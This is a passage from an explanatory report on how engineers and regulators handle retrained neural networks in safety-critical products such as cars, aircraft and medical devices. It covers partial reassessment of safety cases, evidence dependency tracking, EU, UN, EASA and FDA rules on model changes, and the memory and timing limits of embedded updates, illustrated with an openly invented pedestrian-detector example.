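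*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a revised version, using a stop-sign detector as the example. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. The revision adds a log of deployment assumptions, in which engineers record the hardware, sensors and software libraries they expect the product to use. In the example, developers train the network in TensorFlow, but the car needs TensorFlow Lite, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The engineers therefore rerun the verification tests on the car's hardware.

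### Transfer assurance, from monitor to partial reassessment

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers currently repeat all six stages and write a new safety case after any retraining. It proposes **transfer assurance**, in which some parts of the safety case stay fixed while engineers reassess the others. The idea comes from transfer learning, which keeps many of a network's layers and retrains only the rest on new data.

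The work begins before release, when engineers search the safety case for conditions that would undermine it if they changed, and build monitors to detect those changes. For example, the safety case for a speech recogniser may record that its developers trained it on adult voices. In that case, nobody has shown that the recogniser meets its requirements for children, so it needs a monitor that detects children's voices.

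Monitors can also check how often an event occurs. In another example from Picardi and colleagues, a classifier is right 87% of the time and the product meets the object in question once every 10 hours, so the classifier makes an error about every 77 hours. If the object starts to appear every hour, the classifier makes an error about every 8 hours, although it is as accurate as before. They suggest a monitor that counts the network's predictions of the object. This monitor cannot count objects that the network misses, so it needs support from other sensors.

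The right answer is rarely available while a product is in use, so most monitors rely on indirect signs. If a car's network reports a 30 mph sign on a British motorway, it has probably misread something, and satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway. A moisture sensor can warn of fog too thick for the camera. Frequent emergency stops suggest that something is wrong but don't identify the cause.

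A monitor's warning triggers an impact assessment, and so does a developer's wish to improve the network. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to make this assessment, because it takes judgement and an understanding of why the monitor exists. The assessors write a report on which parts of the safety case the change affects. They then decide whether to:

- restrict the conditions of use, and narrow the safety case to match;
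- revise the safety case but leave the network alone;
- retrain the network and update the safety case.

If they retrain, they should choose a training method that limits how much they must reassess. They then repeat the affected parts of AMLAS, revise the monitors and release the new version, and the cycle starts again with the next warning.

Picardi and colleagues' speech example ends with the monitor, so the continuation here is invented. Suppose the recogniser operates a powered gate, and the monitor detects that children are using it. Ignoring children's voices would be reasonable when a child says "open" but dangerous when a child says "stop", so the manufacturer decides to retrain the recogniser. Its engineers collect and label recordings of children, keep the early layers fixed and train the later ones on both age groups. They need new evidence about the children's recordings and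 new tests with children. They can keep the labels on the old adult recordings, but they have to repeat the tests with adults because the later layers process every voice. The old monitor would still give a warning for every child, so they replace it with one that detects voices outside the new training data, such as those of toddlers.

Transfer assurance is built around partial reassessment but does not specify how to carry it out. Picardi and colleagues say that they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a network trained in increments, and that no guidance exists on when to collect new data and when to restrict the network's use instead.

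### Which part has changed?

The argument for proportionate reassessment has two premises:

1. The change affects a part that engineers can identify.
2. The evidence about everything else is still valid.
3. Therefore engineers need to reassess only the affected part.

The usual objection is that a network's parts depend on each other, so correcting a detector's false alarm about a bicycle can make it miss a wheelchair user, as in the made-up example with two weights.

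A safety case is easier than a network to divide into parts that can be updated separately. *The missing link* (2021) describes a safety case for the perception components of automated vehicles. In it, the task determines the structure of the argument and nearly all the claims, and only the measured limits on errors depend directly on the network. When engineers retrain the network, they measure these limits again, and the figures higher up in the argument follow from the new measurements. They can use the same test data, although the data become less useful if the manufacturer keeps reusing them.

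For the pedestrian detector, this means the engineers treat the whole network as the part that has changed. They measure both miss rates again but keep the hazard analysis and the 2% and 4% limits. The first premise then holds despite the entanglement. The second premise holds only if the evidence about the rest of the car does not depend on which mistakes the old network made.

### Frozen layers, fixed interfaces and independent safeguards

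Engineers can try to limit what retraining changes by freezing some layers, as Cheng and Yan did for their model car, so that evidence about the values those layers produce remains valid. Picardi and colleagues suggest that frozen portions may not need new assurance work. But the safety requirements apply to the network's final answer, and the retrained layers can produce a different answer from the same values. All 500 wheelchair cases therefore still need a new result, although freezing saves computation and preserves some proofs. The engineers must also check that the frozen layers are unchanged in the 8-bit copy, because a converter given new calibration images may set different step sizes for them.

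Another approach is to define an interface contract that specifies what the rest of the product can rely on from the network, and to keep that contract unchanged across updates. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that meets the contract may need only local reassessment, while a change to the boundary between components may invalidate several claims that depend on it. There are not yet principled rules for deciding how much to reassess.

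A contract helps only if it covers everything the other components rely on. Suppose it allows a detector to miss a pedestrian in 20% of frames, and the car decides by majority vote over five frames. If the misses are independent, the car overlooks the pedestrian about 6% of the time. A retrained detector might also miss 20% of frames, but tend to miss either all five or none. It would still meet the contract, but the car would overlook the pedestrian about 20% of the time. The contract should therefore also limit how often misses occur together.

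Independent safeguards can take some of the burden off the network. The AMLAS guidance lets engineers set less demanding requirements for a network when a component without machine learning provides a backup. Retraining does not alter the backup, but it can alter the errors that the backup has to catch. Imagine that a radar system catches 60% of the detector's misses among wheelchair users and 95% of its misses among other pedestrians. For the manufacturer's first retraining, this gives:

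| | Other pedestrians missed by both systems | Wheelchair users missed by both systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5% of 170 = 8.5 | 40% of 10 = 4 | 12.5 |
| New version | 5% of 120 = 6 | 40% of 30 = 12 | 18 |

The detector misses fewer people than before and the radar's performance is unchanged, but together they miss 44% more people. The old figure for the share of the detector's misses that the radar detects, about 93%, no longer applies.

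*Provably Safe Model Updates* describes a method that does not require the network to have separable parts. Before retraining, a program calculates a region of parameter values and proves that every network in it meets a chosen specification, such as good performance on an earlier task. If training produces parameters outside the region, the program moves them back into it. A region containing only the old parameters is always valid but allows no update. With several tasks, the parameters must lie in every task's region, so each added task can only reduce the room for later updates. The guarantee covers only the chosen specification.

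### The case for reassessing everything

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) assumes that established procedures are adequate for changes to ordinary components. It says that engineers who change a learned component are "almost certain" to need extra work to show that the change is correct and has introduced no unintended behaviour, though they may be able to reuse some earlier evidence.

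The best argument for full reassessment is that a partial one requires engineers to predict what a change could affect, and they are poor at predicting this for a retrained network. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests targeted regression tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the whole system when core behaviour or exposure to hazards changes. But engineers may not know whether a retraining is minor until they have tested the new version thoroughly. Ten updates that each look too minor for a full review may also add up to a network very different from the one in the original safety case.

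Full reassessment has risks of its own. If it takes six months, customers meanwhile drive with faults that the update would have corrected. The cost may also discourage a manufacturer from making small improvements.

After retraining the detector, it is sensible to repeat every test of the network's behaviour and save effort on the rest of the safety case. The tests are quick to repeat. The 10,000 night cases take less than six minutes if each is one image and the car's processor handles 30 images a second. Hazard analysis, labelling and expert review take people much longer, and their results often remain valid after retraining. The manufacturer should still carry out a full review from time to time to catch the accumulated effect of small changes, and sooner if the law requires it.

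### Recording what each piece of evidence depends on

A change impact analysis is only as good as the records it uses. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), from the German institute Fraunhofer IKS and from Siemens, make these records searchable by attaching tags such as "braking distance" or "false positive" to the evidence and assumptions in a safety case. They also turn as many of these items as possible into formulas or measurements, so that a computer can check whether each one still holds.

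Their example is a factory vehicle with a camera-based emergency brake. The safety case treats false alarms as a nuisance rather than a danger, on the assumption that any vehicle behind stays at least its own braking distance away. Suppose the vehicles behind travel at 2 metres per second, slow down by 1 metre per second every second and stay 3 metres back. They need 2 metres to stop, so the assumption holds. In another factory, vehicles with the same braking and spacing travel at 3 metres per second. They need 4.5 metres to stop, so a false alarm could cause a collision. The assumption no longer holds even though the network has not changed, and searching the safety case for "braking distance" would find it.

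Cheng and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. If all the evidence is still valid, engineers only update the figures in the safety case, though they may want to repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence has become invalid, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the structure of the argument no longer fits, they have to rewrite the argument. This happens when engineers replace a network that draws boxes around objects with one that labels every pixel, because the new network can fail in different ways.

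Two proposals from 2026 attach a list of dependencies to each piece of evidence. In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, the list can include the model, dataset, tools and hardware. A new compiler may invalidate tests of the software on the device without affecting the approval of the requirements. Engineers may reuse evidence only if its list is complete and nothing on it has changed.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) also gives each piece of evidence an expiry date and takes the size of the change into account. Its worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. After a minor update to the agent's model, staff must repeat the test of whether a separate check blocks oversized refunds. A major update immediately invalidates the old test result, but does not affect the result of a drill that measures how quickly the monitoring detects a failure. If an evidence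 record lists no dependencies, any change above the smallest size requires a retest.

An incomplete list is more dangerous than an empty one. Suppose the manufacturer's record for its 8-bit test lists the parameters and the processor but not the calibration images. If the manufacturer later converts the same network with new images, the record will appear unaffected, even though the new images can change some of the network's answers. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not cover many small changes adding up, and advises organisations to set their own limit.

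Several methods search for affected claims automatically. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) mentions some that use language processing and others that follow links between the argument and the system's design. One works only with a particular template for machine-learning components, and another needs people to remove false alarms.

### Three changes to the pedestrian detector

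The table applies change impact analysis to the invented manufacturer, on the assumption that the network's structure, the requirements and the operating domain stay the same.

| Change | Claims to reopen | Tests and proofs to repeat | Assumptions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New parameters, same processor** | The new training data are suitable. The training process was sound. The network meets both miss limits. The device model is close enough to the trained model. The car copes with the network's errors. | Both miss-rate tests, on the training computers and in the car. A case-by-case comparison with the old version. Proofs that involve changed layers. Braking tests. | Intermediate values fit the 8-bit ranges. Safeguards catch the new errors as well as they caught the old ones. The old version's road record is still relevant. |
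| **Same parameters, new processor** | The test computers represent the one in the car. The device model is close enough to the trained model. The car still meets its requirements and responds in time. | A comparison of outputs with the trained model. Both miss-rate tests in the car. Timing and braking tests. Proofs that rely on the old processor's arithmetic. | The number format, rounding, compiler settings and library versions are as expected. The camera delivers images in the same form. |
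| **New parameters and new processor** | All the claims above, for the new parameters on the new processor. | All the tests and proofs above, with the final tests on the combination that customers will use. | All the assumptions above. The replication margin is correct for the new parameters. |

After retraining, engineers have to re-examine the claims about the device even though the device hasn't changed, because retraining can shrink the replication margin, as in the calculation for the helicopter weight estimator. A new processor affects less of the safety case. Engineers can keep the claims about data and training, and the test results from the training computers, as evidence about the trained model.

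When the parameters and the processor change together, approving each change separately is not enough. Suppose the old version misses 12 of the 500 wheelchair cases on the old processor. With only the new parameters, it misses 17, and with only the new processor, it misses 16. Both results are within the limit of 20, but if the two effects add up, the new version misses 21 on the new processor. The total could be higher still, because the new version may score more pedestrians just above the threshold, where a small rounding difference can turn a detection into a miss. The separate tests are still useful for finding the cause if the combination fails.

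### Trials so far, and safety cases kept up to date

Engineers have used AMLAS to build safety cases for several systems, including the SMIRK emergency brake, a satellite-based wildfire alarm and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Updating such a case after retraining has been tested much less. Picardi and colleagues left real applications of transfer assurance to future work. Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype, and Srivastava's example uses invented data. None of them reports retraining a released product and partially reassessing it, so it is still unknown how much work the approach saves or how often it would miss a claim that needed reopening.

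*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found the maintenance of safety cases largely manual, costly and prone to error. The survey also found that change impact analyses tend to overestimate the effects of a change, so engineers redo work they could have kept. In the paper's proposed framework, monitors reopen a claim when one of its assumptions fails or confidence in the claim drops below a set level, such as 0.95. After a change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to replace first based on its cost and its importance for safety.

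So far, only the part that works before release has been built. It was demonstrated on the patrol rules of an imaginary robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. A program rewrites the relevant part of the safety case whenever the results from one verification tool change, but people still have to link the results from a second tool by hand. Patrol rules are also far easier to verify than a neural network that processes camera images.

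The German driverless-train project safe.trAIn has specified a similar cycle for networks that engineers update often. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes how a train that meets an unfamiliar situation switches to a safe state and sends back a report, which developers use in the next version of the network and its safety case. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, calls the general pattern "continuous recertification".

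*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for systems that change frequently. The template's central claim compares the new version's safety with the old one's, and the evidence includes regression tests, incident trends and release approvals. Every item needs a date and an automatic link to earlier versions. For the pedestrian detector, the comparison would have to include the wheelchair cases separately, and both versions would still have to meet the fixed limits. Without those limits, the detector could slowly get worse over a series of versions, even if each was almost as safe as the one before.

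The monitors that keep such a safety case current usually give less information than the case needs. *CUBICS* notes that they tend to report constraint violations without estimating the probability of failure. A monitor in the car could report that a street is darker than any in the training images, but the manufacturer would not know whether the detector misses more than 2% of pedestrians there. Paterson and colleagues list as an open question how to monitor a product so that its requirements and evidence stay valid throughout its life. In aviation, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) found that practical guidance for the period after release is still vague or left to developers and operators.

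## What regulators and standards require when a model changes

Many products need official approval before sale, and the approval covers the design that the authority examined. If the product's neural network changes, someone has to decide whether the approval still applies. The change may be small enough for the manufacturer to release on its own responsibility, it may need a new approval, or it may fall within a plan that the authority accepted beforehand.

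Medical devices, cars and aircraft each have their own rules for changes to a deployed model, and the EU's AI Act adds general ones. Whichever rules apply, the manufacturer still has to test a retrained model, because testing is usually the only way to tell how serious the change is.

### When a changed product counts as a new one

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must complete a **conformity assessment**, a check that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A later change may be a **substantial modification**. The definition, as set out in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment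 and that do at least one of the following:

- affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
- alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantially modified system counts as a new one. The Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new conformity assessment even if the system stays with its current user. The Commission's guide to product rules lets the provider keep tests and documents about aspects that the change did not affect. After retraining, the provider may be able to keep the hazard analysis, but it will have to repeat most tests of the network's answers.

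The Act's preamble also gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of something that may affect compliance (European Commission, *Recital 128*). Moving the same parameters to a new processor could therefore require a new assessment. That seems reasonable, given how many answers changed in Rane's 8-bit conversions.

Routine retraining is harder to classify. CERRE describes a company that regularly retrains its applicant-ranking tool on the latest twelve months of job applications. The data are the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. The invented pedestrian detector had the same problem when its overall miss rate fell but its misses among wheelchair users tripled. CERRE suggests that official guidelines treat a significant change in performance, bias or robustness as a sign of substantial modification. The Commission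 was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

American law on medical devices has a similar rule. Most devices that need clearance go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if the intended use changes in a major way. Even an improvement can require one, because retraining a scanner's network so that it misses far fewer tumours significantly affects the scanner's effectiveness.

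### Which products the AI Act covers, and from when

A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers give late technical standards and delays in setting up national arrangements as reasons for changing the law. The official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, sets these dates:

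| Type of high-risk system | When the main requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment or critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars, aircraft, trains and machinery | Not directly, only through each industry's own rules |

The Act's classification rules do not apply until those dates, so no system is legally high-risk yet and the rule on substantial modification has no practical effect.

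The pedestrian detector belongs in the last row. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain detailed rules for cars and aircraft, but the Act itself does not require a new conformity assessment when a car's network changes. Machinery has been in this group since July. CERRE notes that the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, contains a similar definition of substantial modification. The Commission must also add AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

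The Act's high-risk rules will not apply to systems already on sale when the rules begin unless their designs change significantly after that date. The preamble describes such a change as equivalent to a substantial modification. This exemption may discourage updates. Suppose a company starts selling a network for reading X-rays to private clinics in 2027. The rules will not apply to it while the design stays the same, but a major retraining in 2029 could bring the whole system under them, so the company might put off an update that would help patients. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change.

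### Software updates in approved cars

In Europe and many other places, a car manufacturer needs **type approval**. An authority examines the design and a few sample vehicles, and the manufacturer may then sell any number of cars that match them. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars instead.

UN Regulation 156, adopted in June 2020, covers vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. It defines software as data as well as instructions, so a new file of parameters counts as a software update even if the code stays the same. Before an authority approves a type of vehicle, the manufacturer must have a **software update management system**, a set of procedures for assessing, checking and recording updates. The authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

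For each update, the manufacturer has to work out whether:

- any entry in the approval file needs to change;
- the earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle;
- changes to the vehicle's functions affect its approval.

If none of these applies, the manufacturer records its assessment and can release the update without asking the authority. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. An identification number called an RXSWIN links each approved function to the software that implements it, and the manufacturer must change this number when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. The regulation also sets conditions for installing updates safely.

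Old test results can still cover a car after its network has become worse. In the original version of UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking, the pedestrian tests use a soft dummy that crosses the road in daylight. A car whose retrained detector misses 30 of 500 wheelchair users at night might stop for the dummy every time. Regulation 156 also requires the manufacturer to confirm that the update has passed verification and validation, but it does not specify the limits. The invented manufacturer set its own 4% limit for wheelchair users, and a competitor without such a limit could release the same network.

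A new processor is a change of hardware, so the ordinary approval rules apply. In the EU, the manufacturer must report any change to the information in its approval file. The approval authority then decides whether to revise the file, extend the existing approval or require a new approval.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, gives more specific guidance on neural networks. Manufacturers that follow it build an assurance argument for the AI system, much like a safety case, and keep checking that argument against data from cars in use. When they change the network, they identify the affected parts of the argument, repeat the relevant development and testing, and update the argument before release. The specification is voluntary. It sets no maximum miss rate, so two manufacturers could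 both follow it and accept detectors with quite different miss rates.

### The 2026 rules on driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for self-driving vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, while a parallel global technical regulation also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. Each country has to put the global technical regulation into effect through its own rules, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

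Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The global text also requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

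This approach suits neural networks better than a short list of track tests, which a retrained network could pass while getting worse in situations the tests don't cover. But it leaves more to judgement. Suppose a retrained network in a driverless car misses fewer pedestrians overall but more wheelchair users. Even a careful human driver sometimes fails to see a wheelchair user at night, and the standard alone does not settle how many misses are too many. The authority has to judge whether the manufacturer has updated the safety case properly and answered that question convincingly in it.

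On the usual timetable, Regulation 185 would take effect around January 2027. The treaty behind it gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. Regulation 156, for example, was adopted in June 2020 and entered into force the following January. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026 as the date for the rules, which is unlikely to be right for Regulation 185.

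These rules apply to systems that perform the entire driving task. The hypothetical detector helps a human driver, so the rules would cover it only if the manufacturer put the same network into a driverless car.

### Changes to an approved aircraft

European aviation rules divide changes to an aircraft's design into minor and major ones. A minor change has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. EASA approves major changes, but a company whose design organisation it has approved can classify its own changes and approve minor ones, along with certain major ones if EASA has given it that right. Retraining a collision-avoidance network would be hard to justify as a minor change.

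The existing standard for aircraft software, called ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States, lets engineers verify a file of parameters separately from the program that reads it, so they can change the file without verifying the whole program again. The helicopter weight estimator already keeps its parameters in a separate file. However, engineers must be able to verify all of the program's behaviour that depends on the file's contents. An ordinary program's file might hold a fuel-tank capacity or a speed limit, but a neural network's file determines almost everything the program does, so the provision saves work on the code but saves very little testing.

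EASA has published non-binding guidance on machine learning for Level 1 applications, which assist people, and Level 2 applications, in which people and AI work as a team. The guidance covers how developers should convert and verify a network. EASA also expects them to plan which data the aircraft will record, so that engineers can keep assessing safety after release. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications on trustworthy AI, which would give applicants a firmer basis than guidance.

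EUROCAE and SAE International have been working together since 2019 on the industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE lists it as a draft. The standard covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems and equipment that contain machine learning. It applies only to networks that engineers train before release on examples with known answers.

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft was open for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's target is now 31 December 2026. A supporting document, a set of use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning (in which a network learns by trial and error) are due by 30 June 2027. After the standard is published, aviation authorities will still need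 to accept it before companies can rely on it for approval.

### Agreeing future changes to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed method for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a **predetermined change control plan** that describes the changes it expects to make later. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve these plans in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance for devices with AI two years later, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) reported, and issued the current version in August 2025.

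The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts. The right-hand column is an invented example for the pedestrian detector, and no vehicle authority currently offers such a plan.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A list of specific changes to the device | Retrain on new night images from the same camera. Keep the network's structure, the 8-bit format and the processor. |
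| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each version, with limits that it must meet | Start from the previous version. Test on the car's processor. Allow at most 200 misses in 10,000 cases and 20 in the 500 wheelchair cases. |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of several changes together, and how the protocol controls the risks | New images may lead to more misses in some groups. Count each group separately, and compare every version with the first one as well as the last. |

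The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes in the plan, each specific enough to test. These changes should generally keep the device within its original intended use. If a new version fails to meet the plan's limits, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, but can train another version or submit a new application.

Caption Health's Caption Guidance is an authorised device with a predetermined change control plan. The software uses AI to show people without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get a good image of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later drew attention to the plan. The agency's rule for this class of device requires a protocol for future changes. Manufacturers must specify how large a change in the technical specifications or intended use could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and give the measures,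 limits and methods of analysis for testing any change the protocol covers.

The detector's first retraining shows why the choice of limits in a plan matters. The new version met the overall limit but missed ten more wheelchair cases than the invented plan allowed, so the manufacturer could not have released it under that plan. If the plan had overlooked wheelchair users and set only the overall limit, the authority's advance approval would have covered the same version.

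### Planned changes under the AI Act

Similarly, under the AI Act's definition, a change that the provider planned in the first conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. The Act also specifically exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, but only if the provider determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

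That exemption does not obviously cover a network that engineers retrain offline. The preamble describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which a frozen network does not do. Planned retraining should still fall outside the general definition of a substantial modification, because that definition excludes any foreseen change, however the network learns. CERRE considers a hypothetical hospital system whose maker retrains it under a change control plan, and likewise concludes that the update would probably not be a substantial modification.

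The definition leaves open how specific a plan has to be. A provider could write that it will "retrain periodically on new data", which covers almost any update without setting limits. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that this choice affects how much reassessment is needed later. It also says that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The Commission's guidelines could usefully require numerical limits like those in an American plan.

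Vehicle and aviation authorities give advance approval to organisations more than to particular changes. Under Regulation 156, an authority audits a car maker's update procedures but does not examine a planned series of retrainings. EASA likewise trusts an approved design organisation to handle certain kinds of change. In both cases, the authority depends on the company to recognise which changes need outside review, which is difficult when the change is a retrained network.

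### Products that keep learning in use

The four sets of rules differ most on how to treat a product that can adjust its own parameters after sale, with no engineer checking each new version.

The FDA's guidance allows a plan to include both manual and automatic updates. A plan can also allow local changes, so that copies of the same device in two hospitals gradually become different. The manufacturer has to explain how it will test each version, which is much harder when there are hundreds of them. The AI Act permits a system to keep learning in service within limits that the provider set at the first assessment.

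Regulation 156 would be hard to reconcile with a car that changed its own safety-critical parameters. It is written for updates that the manufacturer assesses and records before release, and it requires the manufacturer to keep data for checking that approved software is intact. If every car had its own parameters, there would be no single approved version to check them against. EASA's guidance and the draft of ED-324 both cover networks that stay fixed after approval and exclude learning in service.

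### The four sets of rules compared

| Rules | What triggers a new approval | Evidence for a changed network | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US medical devices** | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use, unless it follows an accepted plan | Results that meet the plan's limits, or a new application | The FDA accepts the plan. The manufacturer then judges whether each version meets it. |
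| **EU AI Act** (high-risk rules from December 2027) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | A new conformity assessment, with earlier evidence about unaffected aspects | The provider first. An independent assessor also takes part where the law requires one, and authorities can challenge the result. |
| **UN vehicle rules** | An update that alters the approval file, makes test results out of date or affects approved functions | An impact assessment, a record of successful tests and, for driverless vehicles, a safety case that still holds | The manufacturer judges the effect. The approval authority grants any extension or new approval. |
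| **European aviation** | Any change to the approved design, with a stricter process for major changes | Proof that the aircraft still meets the certification requirements, with EASA's guidance for the network | EASA, or an approved design organisation within its rights |

In every row, the manufacturer judges the change first. If it wrongly decides that a retraining is routine, the authority may not hear of the change until something goes wrong.

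### Should authorities approve changes in advance?

A plan approved in advance forces the manufacturer to choose its tests and limits before it sees the new version's results. This is a better argument for advance approval than the usual one, which is speed. With an approved plan, the manufacturer can correct a fault without waiting for a review, and it has less reason to save up improvements for one large update.

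A detector that misses too many wheelchair users on the road can still pass a test by luck, and each further attempt makes that more likely. If an authority reviews only finished updates, a manufacturer could run five tests and submit the best result, and the authority may never learn about the other four. The plan can prevent this by naming one test in advance.

A drawback is that the authority approves a procedure without seeing the network it will produce. Retraining can make the network worse for groups that the plan does not mention. A test set also becomes less useful when the manufacturer reuses it for successive versions, since ten updates under one plan could all meet its limits on test cases that the engineers had come to know well.

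An update can also be harmless in its own device but cause trouble elsewhere, as in CERRE's hospital example. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system, from another company, monitors patients on the ward and uses a more sensitive alarm for those in the high-risk group. The first company retrains its network under an approved plan, and the network's estimates for elderly patients become more accurate.

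Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version placed 30 of every 100 elderly patients in the high-risk group and the new one places only 20 there. Ten patients now get a less sensitive alarm. The new estimates of their surgical risk may be correct, but the second company tested its alarms with the old groups, and some of those ten patients may have benefited from the more sensitive alarm. Neither company has broken its plan, and nobody has tested the alarms with the new groups. CERRE considers it unsettled who should be responsible.

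A full review of every update might also miss this if the authority looked at one device at a time. A plan could at least require the manufacturer to warn the makers of connected systems and give them time to run their own tests.

Advance approval is therefore easiest to defend for a narrow change, such as retraining on more images from the same camera for use on the same roads and the same processor. It is much harder to defend for a move to a new country or a new processor, because the authority would have to guess which tests will matter. Even for a narrow change, the plan needs separate limits for the groups most at risk, and the manufacturer needs new test cases for successive versions. An authority could also let each plan expire after a year or a fixed number of updates, and then examine the accumulated changes, including any harm to groups that the original plan left out.

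## Why models in embedded products are hard to replace

Once a manufacturer is allowed to release a retrained network, it still has to get that network running in cars that customers already own. Many cars can receive an **over-the-air update**, which arrives by mobile network or Wi-Fi and saves the owner a trip to the workshop. Replacing a model safely is much harder than sending a file, because the manufacturer must know that the new version fits the car's computer, meets its requirements there and starts correctly after installation. The manufacturer also needs a way to remove the new version if it turns out to be dangerous.

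### Fixed memory, time and operations

A car's computer has the memory it left the factory with. Suppose the pedestrian detector has 10 million parameters. A 32-bit number takes four bytes and an 8-bit number takes one, so the detector needs this much storage:

| | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 40 MB | 10 MB |
| New copy, with the old one kept in reserve | 80 MB | 20 MB |

If the car has 24 MB set aside for the detector, two 10 MB copies fit at 8 bits per parameter. If the next version has 13 million parameters, it needs 13 MB and still fits beside the old copy. Another update of that size would not fit, because the two 13 MB copies would need 26 MB. The manufacturer must then shrink the network, take storage from something else, or erase the old version before writing the new one, which leaves the car no working version to go back to. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would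 halve the network's size, but the extra rounding would change some of its outputs.

The detector also needs working memory while it runs. A single layer that calculates 64 values for each point on a 320-by-240 grid needs 4.9 MB to store its output, even at 8 bits per value.

Time is just as limited. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. If the old version takes 28 milliseconds and the new one does a quarter more work, the new one takes 35, and the computer can process only every second image. A car that decides by majority vote over five images then needs 0.33 seconds to collect them instead of 0.17. At 50 km/h it travels another 2.3 metres in that time, so a more accurate detector could still make the car brake later. Kuwajima and colleagues list required memory and execution time, along with accuracy, among the qualities that matter in a safety-critical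 model. Delseny and colleagues point out that the execution time must also be predictable.

Accelerators add another limit, because each supports only certain operations. On one Qualcomm accelerator, a single unsupported operation split a detection network into six parts. If the car's general-purpose processor has to take over between the parts and each of the five interruptions takes 2 milliseconds, together they use 10 of the 33 milliseconds available to the network.

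Retraining a network without changing its structure avoids most of these problems, because the new version has the same size and uses the same operations. The limits matter when engineers can correct a fault only by using a larger or different network.

### Several generations of computer in one fleet

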